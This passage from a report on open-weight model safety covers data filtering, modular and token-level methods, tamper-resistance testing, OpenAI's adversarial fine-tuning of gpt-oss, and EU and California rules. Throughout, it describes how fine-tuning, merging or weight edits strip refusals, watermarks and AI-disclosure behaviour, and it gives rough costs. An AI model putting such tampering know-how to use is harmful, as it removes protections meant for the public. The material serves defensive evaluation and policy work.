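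Both obstacles hinder a lone amateur, but like refusals, they protect the public only until one capable group pays to restore the model and uploads it. A developer who cites data filtering as a safeguard should therefore state the costs of computing and data separately, and say whether suitable data is already public.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt even if its training data left that subject out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was included. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine could therefore restore its access to some of the knowledge that filtering removed, without any change to the weights.

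How much this matters depends on what the user could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search directly, so the model adds little. That seems right for looking up a fact. The argument is less convincing for a long task in which the model has to combine many sources and correct the user's mistakes. Their tests used short questions and didn't cover such tasks.

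Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even with the abstract in the prompt, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. But no model, even with both defences, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text in the prompt.

### Habits, narrow subjects and gpt-oss

Filtering is much less effective at preventing harmful behaviour than at keeping out dangerous knowledge. Other researchers have trained models on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text, and these models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these filtered models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

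Filtering may work better on scientific knowledge than on behaviour because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, which can be removed. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no particular facts. A model can assemble an insult from words it learned in civil text, and it may need to have seen abuse to recognise it. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. It implies that developers cannot make a model refuse harmful requests by filtering its training data.

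Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering a whole field of science or engineering out of the training data gives durable protection, while filtering out a narrow topic does not. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model that had never read about software vulnerabilities would be bad at hacking, but also at finding and repairing bugs. This gap is serious because open-weight models have come closest to the frontier in cybersecurity.

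OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss, and its own researchers found that this had little effect. Casper and colleagues infer from this that the details of a filter matter, but they cannot say which ones, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it. The statement "we filtered the training data" in a model card could describe either the filter in *Deep Ignorance* or one that achieved almost nothing. A buyer or regulator should ask what share of documents the developer removed and how the model scores on the filtered subject before and after fine-tuning.

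### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole article, even if only one paragraph of it is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and chose medicine as the subject to remove, because models this small contain too little knowledge about weapons to give a useful measurement.

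For the largest model, hiding medical tokens during training left it about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering out whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams, while their results in subjects outside biology and medicine stayed about the same. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as undoing RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

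Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about. After the same refusal training, the model trained with hidden tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A developer can therefore train a filtered model to refuse, but should test that it refuses the right questions.

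### Pushing the model away from a subject

Some dangerous material always gets past a filter. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore also use some of the discarded documents as negative examples. They filter out the most medical fifth of the training data and draw the negative examples from the most medical twentieth. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on these examples, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

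They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed before it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and negative steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

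The ratio rises steeply with size, and the models lost little general ability. They lost more ability in biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, than in other subjects, though less than in medicine.

The barrier is still tiny in absolute terms: by the same rule as before, training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes one H100 about half a minute. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer medical questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer attacks, the model with negative steps matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical text well before the attack ended, but at the end it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. A claim about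 resistance should therefore specify which test is used to judge recovery.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

The largest language model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. If 300 million tokens were also enough for an ordinary model with 70 billion weights, the computing would cost about $350. But the evidence is mixed on whether the number of tokens needed changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training. With filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's models needed about the same small number of tokens at every size.

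Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in models that process proteins instead of words. Developers of such models often publish the weights, and they already use filtering as a safeguard. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster.

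Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with size but stayed under $80 even for the largest model. The price of data offers less protection here than it might for a chatbot, since most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard. They also suggest controlling access to the models or to the dangerous data. If a model is released openly, only access to the data can still be controlled.

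The filter's mistakes may also do more harm in a larger model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so a small amount of mislabelled text could be enough to teach a dangerous skill. A large model may therefore need a stricter filter than the one that worked on a small model, and the developer may discover this only after paying for the full training run.

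### Storing dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering deprives everyone of the knowledge, including a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to want it. Training a second, unfiltered frontier model for such users would be prohibitively expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to get both versions from one training run, using a method they call GRAM.

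GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. On virology text, training updates the virology modules with every example but updates the shared weights less often or not at all. Deleting those modules should remove most of what the model learned about virology. A developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users and publish the weights without the sensitive modules.

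In a GRAM model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as never training on that subject. The removal also held up well against malicious fine-tuning, while a method that suppressed knowledge after training did not. Results were similar for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering, because what the model learned from unlabelled virology text still tended to end up in the virology module.

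Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions, as nearly every released model must. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes something similar for mixture-of-experts models that have already learned a dangerous subject. The method adds new experts, moves the dangerous knowledge into them, clears remaining traces from the original weights with RMU, and removes the new experts before release. The developer would not have to retrain the model from scratch. But the method depends partly on removing knowledge from weights that once held it, which earlier methods have failed to do, so it needs the same independent retests as TAR.

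Companies that publish weights are interested in such methods but do not yet rely on them. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company sets out to study whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, by choosing the training data or by changing the model afterwards. It calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution".

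### Why filtering cannot secure a watermark or a disclosure

Data filtering works by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, so undoing it means adding that knowledge, which takes data and training. Filtering can't protect a watermark, because a watermark is a pattern that the developer has put into the weights and wants to keep there, and ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked text wears it away. Even if the developer replaced every unmarked document in the training data with marked text, the next person to fine-tune the model would still use unmarked text written by people.

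The same applies to telling users that they are talking to an AI. A model needs no rare knowledge to claim to be human. Its training data includes countless letters, interviews and forum posts in which people describe their jobs and families, and a developer who removed them all would have very little left to train on. Filtering might help a little. For example, removing other chatbots' conversations could make the model less likely to name the wrong company as its developer. But a model learns to disclose that it is an AI mainly from examples that the developer adds late in training, and training on later examples can replace that behavior.

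A model trained on filtered data may fail to explain how to make a weapon because it doesn't know how, but it may still try to help and give a wrong answer. Filtering alone therefore does not satisfy a rule that requires the model to refuse, though it could satisfy a rule that limits what the model can help someone do.

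## Testing safeguards before the weights are released

A developer who filters training data, hardens refusals or builds in a watermark still has to test before release how much of that protection survives modification. Casper and colleagues note that no standard procedure for such tests exists yet, but the experiments on refusals, watermarks and filters suggest a sensible order of work.

### Turning a duty into a number

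Nobody can test the requirement "the model must refuse dangerous requests" until someone specifies the requests, the grader, the pass mark and the changes after which the model must still pass. A testable version might require the model's average StrongREJECT score on 300 specified requests to stay below 0.30 after any change on an agreed list. It would count only changes that leave the model with at least 90% of its original exam score.

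Each safeguard needs its own measure. For a watermark, the measure is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, on text of the kind and length the product will generate. For disclosure, it is the share of answers in which the model says it is an AI, across many wordings of the question. For filtered knowledge, it is accuracy on questions about the filtered subject, preferably with the answer options hidden.

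The evaluator should set the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer can choose one that its model happens to meet. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says developers should ideally publish their risk thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. New tests sometimes make that impractical, so it suggests as a compromise that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation begins.

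### Whom to guard against, and with what budget

A company that customises a model for its own product does not want to weaken the safeguards. An amateur with a rented processor and public data may want to, as may a well-funded team that can also buy expertise and specialist data. A safeguard may survive the company's changes but fail within minutes when the amateur attacks it, so an overall rating of "robust" would be of little use to a buyer.

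The tampering budget should cover computing, data and skill. Casper and colleagues point out that different researchers measure tampering in tokens, training steps, computing or effort, which makes results hard to compare. Money is the easiest measure for a regulator to judge, but prices fall, so the evaluator should also record processor-hours.

Larger models cost more to modify. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the 16-bit version of Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, needs at least two terabytes of graphics memory, which sixteen H200 processors could provide. At an assumed $4 an hour per processor, running the model would cost $64 an hour, and training it would take more memory. That might deter a hobbyist, but a small company could easily afford a day at that rate.

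### Which changes to test

The list of harmless changes to test should start with the versions the developer releases. Thinking Machines published Inkling in both 16-bit and compressed versions, and test results from one are weak evidence about the other. The evaluator can then add the changes that downstream modifiers make most often: LoRA and full fine-tuning on typical subjects, further quantization, pruning, and merging. Many more people make these changes than attack a model, and they are also the most likely to act on a warning.

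The hostile modifications tested should include fine-tuning for harmful purposes, direct edits to the weights and interference with the activations. Research has concentrated on fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues say that no testing framework yet covers the full range. At least a few tests should combine two changes, such as fine-tuning followed by quantization, because many models have undergone such combinations by the time they reach users.

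### How many settings to try

Suppose that one in twenty reasonable combinations of fine-tuning settings breaks a safeguard. An evaluator who tries *n* of them at random will miss every harmful one with probability

0.95ⁿ

Five attempts would miss the problem 77% of the time, and 40 attempts, the number TamperBench used for most of its methods, would miss it 13% of the time. Getting below 5% takes 59 attempts, though a search that learns from earlier attempts may need fewer. Casper and colleagues accept that trying everything would cost too much, and say that nobody yet understands which tests are necessary. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts alongside the result.

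The evaluator also needs a limit on lost ability, such as TamperBench's 10%. But if the evaluator measures the loss only against the hardened model's own score, a developer could ruin the model first and then report that it resists tampering. The evaluator should therefore also compare the hardened model's score with that of the ordinary version it came from.

### Following the model during fine-tuning

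A safeguard that lasts 400 steps and then collapses is much better than one that fails at step 50, yet a test of the finished model would rate the two equally. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore measure a model throughout its fine-tuning. Their toolkit trains it on biology text for 500 steps, testing it at the start and after every 100 steps. At each point *t* they calculate

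score(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this score over the whole run. Dividing it by the number of steps gives an average between 0 and 1.

Suppose two hypothetical models both stay at 0.6 for capability while their safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The average score is 0.20 if the fall shows up at step 100 and 0.40 if it shows up only at step 500. Multiplying capability by safety at each point also prevents a model from getting a high score for being safe early in the run and capable later.

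Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini scored highest, at 0.358, and the version of Llama 3 hardened with TAR scored lowest, at roughly 0.15. Over the run, the TAR model got about 92% of the dangerous questions wrong, while random guessing would get about 75% wrong. Its accuracy on the general tests averaged only 14%. It had apparently stopped giving usable answers to almost anything, so a test that counted only its failures on dangerous questions would have made it look very safe.

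Small differences in this ranking mean little. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which scored 0.321, as outperforming an undefended Llama 3.1, which scored 0.316. But changing a single training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. They also used only 100 questions per test, so any one accuracy figure could be off by ten percentage points through chance. A model can also score well on safety because it never learned much biology, and Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-mini ranks first because of its training data.

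An average over the run is also the wrong summary for a worst case. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes get worse and then partly recover, and an attacker can keep a copy from any point along the way. The evaluator should publish the safety and capability curves separately and use the most harmful point at which the model was still useful as the result.

That result should be reported with the cost of the successful run and the cost of the whole search for settings that worked. The first attacker pays for both, but a second attacker who learns the settings pays only for the run, and someone who downloads the modified model pays for neither.

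### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published by OpenAI on 5 August 2025, reports the most detailed published test by a developer of its own open model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They then played that attacker using OpenAI's own training system, which few outsiders could match.

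Wallace and colleagues easily cut the model's refusal rates to nearly zero while largely preserving its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. In biology, they trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser. In cybersecurity, they trained it on challenges from hacking competitions.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. For biology, the comparison also included three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

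| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | One point above o3 and about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below o3 and human experts, above the three open models |
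| Professional hacking-competition challenges | Below o3; any gain over the original was within the margin of error |
| Simulated attacks on a network | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long written questions because it refused them all, so testing only that version would not have shown whether the model could answer them correctly.

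Cybersecurity training helped much less. The original model never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general faults such as managing time badly and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching software for flaws in private might accept that number, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

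The study's "worst case" is better understood as the worst that one strong team achieved. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out might have added more ability. They also left the three Chinese models unmodified, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from those models and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them.

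OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to release the original model. The study examined how dangerous the model could become, but didn't test whether ordinary customisation weakens its refusals, which is what most businesses would want to know.

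Outside reviewers checked the method but did not repeat the experiment. OpenAI says repeating it would have taken too many resources, so it asked them for recommendations instead. It received 22, including 17 from METR, and acted on 11. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. Its recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The brief also left out the quite likely case of a biology start-up heavily retraining the model for its own purposes and then publishing the result.

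METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model High, and it asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasoning. Outsiders can examine the scores but can't check whether they justify OpenAI's conclusion.

### When the baseline drifts upwards

A new model is worth comparing with those already available, because an attacker who can download Kimi K2 gains little from gpt-oss if the two are equally capable, and withholding gpt-oss would deprive everyone else of it. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little after releasing the weights.

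The objection is that each release raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. The baseline rose even during OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found the modified gpt-oss generally stronger. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Its conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what attackers already had therefore depended partly on two models released during the tests.

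Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of some dangerous skill, and each developer may release a model that scores up to 3 points higher than the best one available. Ten releases that each gain 3 points would raise the best score to 80 without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of small advances could carry open models past a dangerous level, and they want developers to consider absolute risk too.

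In its account of the Inkling release, Thinking Machines says a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It still concluded only that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models.

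A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would stop the gradual increase in risk from one release to the next, provided outsiders could see where the limit was. But once one dangerous model is public, blocking others of equal ability protects very little. A regulator could instead ask developers to compare each new model with both the best open model available today and a reference model that stays the same for several years. The second comparison would show how far the whole field had advanced, even if each developer had reported only a small step.

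### What developers report

Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models do not cover tampering tests. They knew of only one frontier release, gpt-oss, that had undergone adversarial fine-tuning tests before publication.

Thinking Machines has since done something similar. Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, it ran internal evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case capabilities. Inkling's model card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) both mention versions with suppressed refusals, which the company used to assess knowledge of weapons and hacking. Neither card gives scores for those versions, so readers can't tell how hard the testers pushed or how much changed.

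The cards do give scores for the models as released, and these show that a refusal test on unmodified weights can reveal little. On the version of StrongREJECT in Inkling's card, where 100% is the safest result, all nine models scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 98.6%, but on a harder set of adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36%.

The French company Mistral opened a public preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral says that before the release it let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test the same model with reduced moderation. This is useful because such a version is closer to what an attacker would end up with. But Mistral kept training the model until the release, and its score on one coding benchmark rose from 28% to 41% in those three weeks,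 according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). Results from the early days of the preview therefore apply to a noticeably weaker model than the one people can now download.

When it released Large 4, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All four figures are for unmodified models, and Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's refusals most of the time despite its 87% refusal rate.

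Other launches have emphasised ability. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December as the best American open-weight model on all seven coding benchmarks it reported, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model that people can run on a high-end desktop computer. Claims like these help an evaluator judge how many people could run a model and how much harm it could do if it lost its refusals, but they are not evidence of how easily it would lose them.

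The 2025 indicator from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, covers eight companies. Seven had released the weights of at least one model: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The indicator records no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of the seven. OpenAI's gpt-oss had the most thorough published test but received the same mark as the others, which shows that a model can be thoroughly tested without being protected against tampering.

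### How a test gives the wrong answer

Testing a safeguard with too few attempts or too few settings usually makes it look stronger than it is, as the retests of TAR showed. When a report says that a safeguard "resisted fine-tuning", readers should look for the number of attempts and the worst result as well as the average.

Testing only one kind of change can also make a safeguard look more durable than it is. A company that only quantized its watermarked model could call the watermark durable without learning that merging weakens it. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tests, developers will have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on a particular evaluation. An inspector could make it harder to tailor safeguards to the test by keeping some of the changes secret until the day of the test.

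Test results for a broken model can be wrong in either direction, because a compliance test may count its nonsense as dangerous and a knowledge test may count its wrong answers as a sign of safety. Reading twenty of its answers would reveal both errors with very little effort.

A watermark test can also mislead if it uses the wrong kind of text. Instruction tuning had largely removed the distilled watermark from chat answers, but a company that tested its customer-service bot on news articles would have concluded that the watermark still worked.

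### A sample report

The model, the tests and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Set-up | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Plover-30B, final version |
| Ordinary modifier | A company customising the model, with up to $500 per run |
| Attacker | One engineer with public data and up to $1,000 per run |
| Routine changes | Rounding to 4 bits, pruning, equal merge with an unmarked version, LoRA, full fine-tuning |
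| Hostile changes | Three kinds of fine-tuning, one direct edit, one change to the activations |
| Attempts | 60 for each of the five kinds of fine-tuning and 10 for each other change, or 350 in total |
| Limit on lost ability | Exam score of at least 55.8%, which is 90% of the original 62%; 41 runs discarded |
| Measurements | Before each fine-tuning run and at ten points during it |
| Cost of the whole test | 4,200 processor-hours at $4, or $16,800 |

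| Safeguard and pass mark (invented) | As released | Worst after routine changes | Worst after hostile changes | Cheapest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: StrongREJECT score of 0.30 or less | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.88 | $12, LoRA on customer-service text |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden: 30% correct or less | 25% | 26% | 43% | $240, hostile fine-tuning |
| Watermark in 200-token chat answers: 80% detected or more, at 1% false positives | 97% | 31% | 4% | Under $1, merge with an unmarked version |
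| Says it is an AI when asked: 95% of answers or more | 99% | 93% | 8% | $12, LoRA on customer-service text |

| Conclusion | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The limit on biology knowledge survives routine changes but fails against the attacker. The other three safeguards fail after routine changes. |
| Claim the developer may make | "In 150 runs of routine customisation, the model did not regain the biology knowledge we filtered out." |
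| Claim the developer may not make | "The model's safeguards are tamper-resistant." |
| Not tested | Budgets above $1,000; languages other than English; combinations of changes; operator instructions that forbid disclosure |

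## Assigning duties once the weights are public

Tests can establish which safeguards fail after modification, but the duty to act on the results must be assigned to a party that can still carry it out. Up to five parties may be involved: the developer who published the weights, anyone who later modifies them, the platform that hosts the files, the operator of the final service, and the site where the service's output circulates.

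| Duty | Who can still perform it after a modification | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and record the results | The modifier, for the altered version | The developer's earlier results describe a different model |
| Keep refusals working | The modifier, by retraining; the operator, by adding filters | Some modifiers want the refusals gone |
| Mark generated content | The operator, in the software that runs the model | People who run the model at home can leave the mark out |
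| Tell users they are dealing with an AI | The operator | A fraudster will not do it |
| Label or remove a stripped model | The hosting platform | Copies remain elsewhere |
| Preserve and display marks | The site that spreads the content | There may be no mark left to display |

A developer can't repair a copy of its model that someone else has altered. Lawmakers therefore have to make the developer meet a duty before release or assign that duty to someone who handles the model afterward.

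### When a modifier takes on duties in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses someone else's model to offer a service under its own name must give users the notices and marks that Article 50 requires, no matter how little it changed the weights. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the original developer keeps the duties attached to the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU.

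A modifier rarely takes over those model duties, which include documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, work to reduce severe risks. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modifier takes them over only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use computing power as an indicator of such a change, and the modifier must have used more than a third of the amount that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields.

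At $4 an hour for an H100 processor running at 40% of its top speed, those two amounts of computing would cost about $9.4 million and $94,000. Removing a safeguard costs far less, and Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, but the threshold of a third of their original training would have been about 183 billion tokens. An attacker could therefore train for hundreds of times longer and still stay below the threshold, or edit the weights directly without any training.

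The computing power used to modify a model indicates reasonably well how much the modifier has taught it, but is a poor measure of how much of a safeguard is left. The European Commission could still argue that a modification that used little computing power significantly increased a model's systemic risk, because the compute threshold is only indicative and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that, according to the guidelines, few current modifications are expected to reach it.

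Even a modifier who crosses the threshold takes on limited duties. The European Commission asks the modifier to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the threshold never applies to the original developer. The developer's own later versions count as the same model, so the developer can't escape its duties by retraining and releasing again.

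The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, though developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Neither date affects someone who strips a model's refusals with little compute and uploads the result, because that person has no duties as a model provider and a bare set of weights carries no Article 50 duties. A threshold based on behaviour would fit this case better. For example, a rule could require anyone who republishes a modified model above a certain size to rerun a standard refusal test and publish the score. An anonymous uploader would ignore the rule, but the large repackagers, whose versions many people download, could comply at little cost.

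### California's hidden mark

California's AI Transparency Act applies to published weights more directly than Article 50 does. The state enacted it in 2024, added rules for platforms in 2025 through Assembly Bill 853, and rewrote much of it through Senate Bill 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. The marking duty covers images, video and audio, but not text.

The California Business and Professions Code's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The final text of Senate Bill 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. As far as technically feasible, these providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content their systems create or alter, apart from minor changes such as cropping. The disclosure has to convey:

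- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", and the provider must offer a free tool that reads it.

The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a developer's analysis written before the final vote, gives the example of a hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned image model that a person in Sacramento can download. That hobbyist now has the same duties as a large company. The law lets providers use a third party's tool instead of building their own, but users must be able to reach it through the system's interface, and someone who publishes only weights has no interface.

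An open-weight developer also can't guarantee that the mark is hard to remove, since users control the model. The Build concludes that either the words "technically feasible" excuse open weights from the requirement or nobody can lawfully publish them in California, and that the bill does not settle which. The first reading seems more likely, because the law contains a procedure for licensees who modify a system until it no longer complies. That procedure would make little sense if lawmakers had meant to ban every system that licensees can modify.

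An in-weights watermark also can't carry all the required contents, because it is fixed when the developer trains the model. It can't record when someone makes a picture or give each picture its own identifier. Only the software around the model can do that. An open-weight developer can publish such software with the weights, which may be all that is feasible, but users can run the model without it. Josh Becker, the senator behind the bill, acknowledged in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) that some marking methods cannot yet withstand deliberate attacks or certain routine changes to a file.

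### What happens when a licensee removes the mark

The 2024 version relied on contracts. A provider had to require its licensees to preserve the system's ability to mark its content, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had removed that ability. A draft from the summer of 2026 still required termination but shortened the deadline to 72 hours.

GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in opposing this. The coalition argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, which lets people build on shared code without fear of losing the right to use it. It also argued that terminating licences was unnecessary because the law already directly covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems.

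Kühn, of the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that the coalition had misunderstood its own licences. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026), he points out that permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms, and that the GPL, a stricter free-software licence, ends automatically when someone breaks its conditions. He also calls the dispute moot because none of the widely used systems is truly free software. This argument applies much better to services that run on a company's servers than to weights that people download.

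WITNESS (2026), a group that works on trustworthy video evidence, defended termination because the original provider's own compliance protects nobody once a licensee strips out the disclosures. The group considered termination the only available way to stop the licensee. It also worried that people would learn to ignore the marks if they saw a mixture of marked and unmarked AI content.

The final law no longer requires the provider to put a particular term in the licence, but the provider must tell licensees about their obligations when it grants one. If the provider then learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to terminate the licensee's permission or send the licensee a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it, and to report back to the provider.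 If no report arrives, or the licensee reports doing neither, the provider must report the licensee to the state's Attorney General.

This removes most of the conflict with irrevocable licences, because a developer who can't terminate can still send a notice. It also gives the modifier a legal duty independent of the licence's wording. But the procedure starts only when the provider knows about a particular licensee, and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that providers have no duty to monitor or investigate. Looking for stripped copies may therefore bring a developer deadlines and paperwork that it would avoid by not looking. The law would work better if hosts and researchers routinely told developers what they found.

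### Hosting platforms and the sites that spread content

From 1 January 2027, a platform that offers the code or weights of generative AI systems for download in California must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. Assembly Bill 853 introduced this rule when the Act covered only the largest providers. Senate Bill 1000 didn't change the rule's wording, but it removed the user threshold, which greatly increased the number of models the rule could affect. The rule has no minimum size for hosts, so it could cover a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

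The law's penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day of non-compliance counts as a new violation for providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but the clause that sets this rule doesn't list hosts or licensees.

A host's duties will depend largely on what it must know before they apply. A host can't tell from a file of weights whether the person who downloads it will run the marking software. The Build expects cautious hosts to filter uploads, block Californian users or require each uploader to declare compliance. Declarations are the least disruptive option, but they prove little unless the host occasionally checks some. Regulators could help by stating that a host has knowledge once it receives a specific, credible report about a model, and by accepting a published marking program as sufficient for bare weights.

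Hugging Face's record suggests that enforcement by hosts will be uneven. In the case Stokel-Walker reported, the company removed one altered model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up. This is consistent with a host responding to publicity and descriptions instead of testing what models do, though one case can't establish that. Under such a policy, uploaders could avoid removal by describing their models discreetly.

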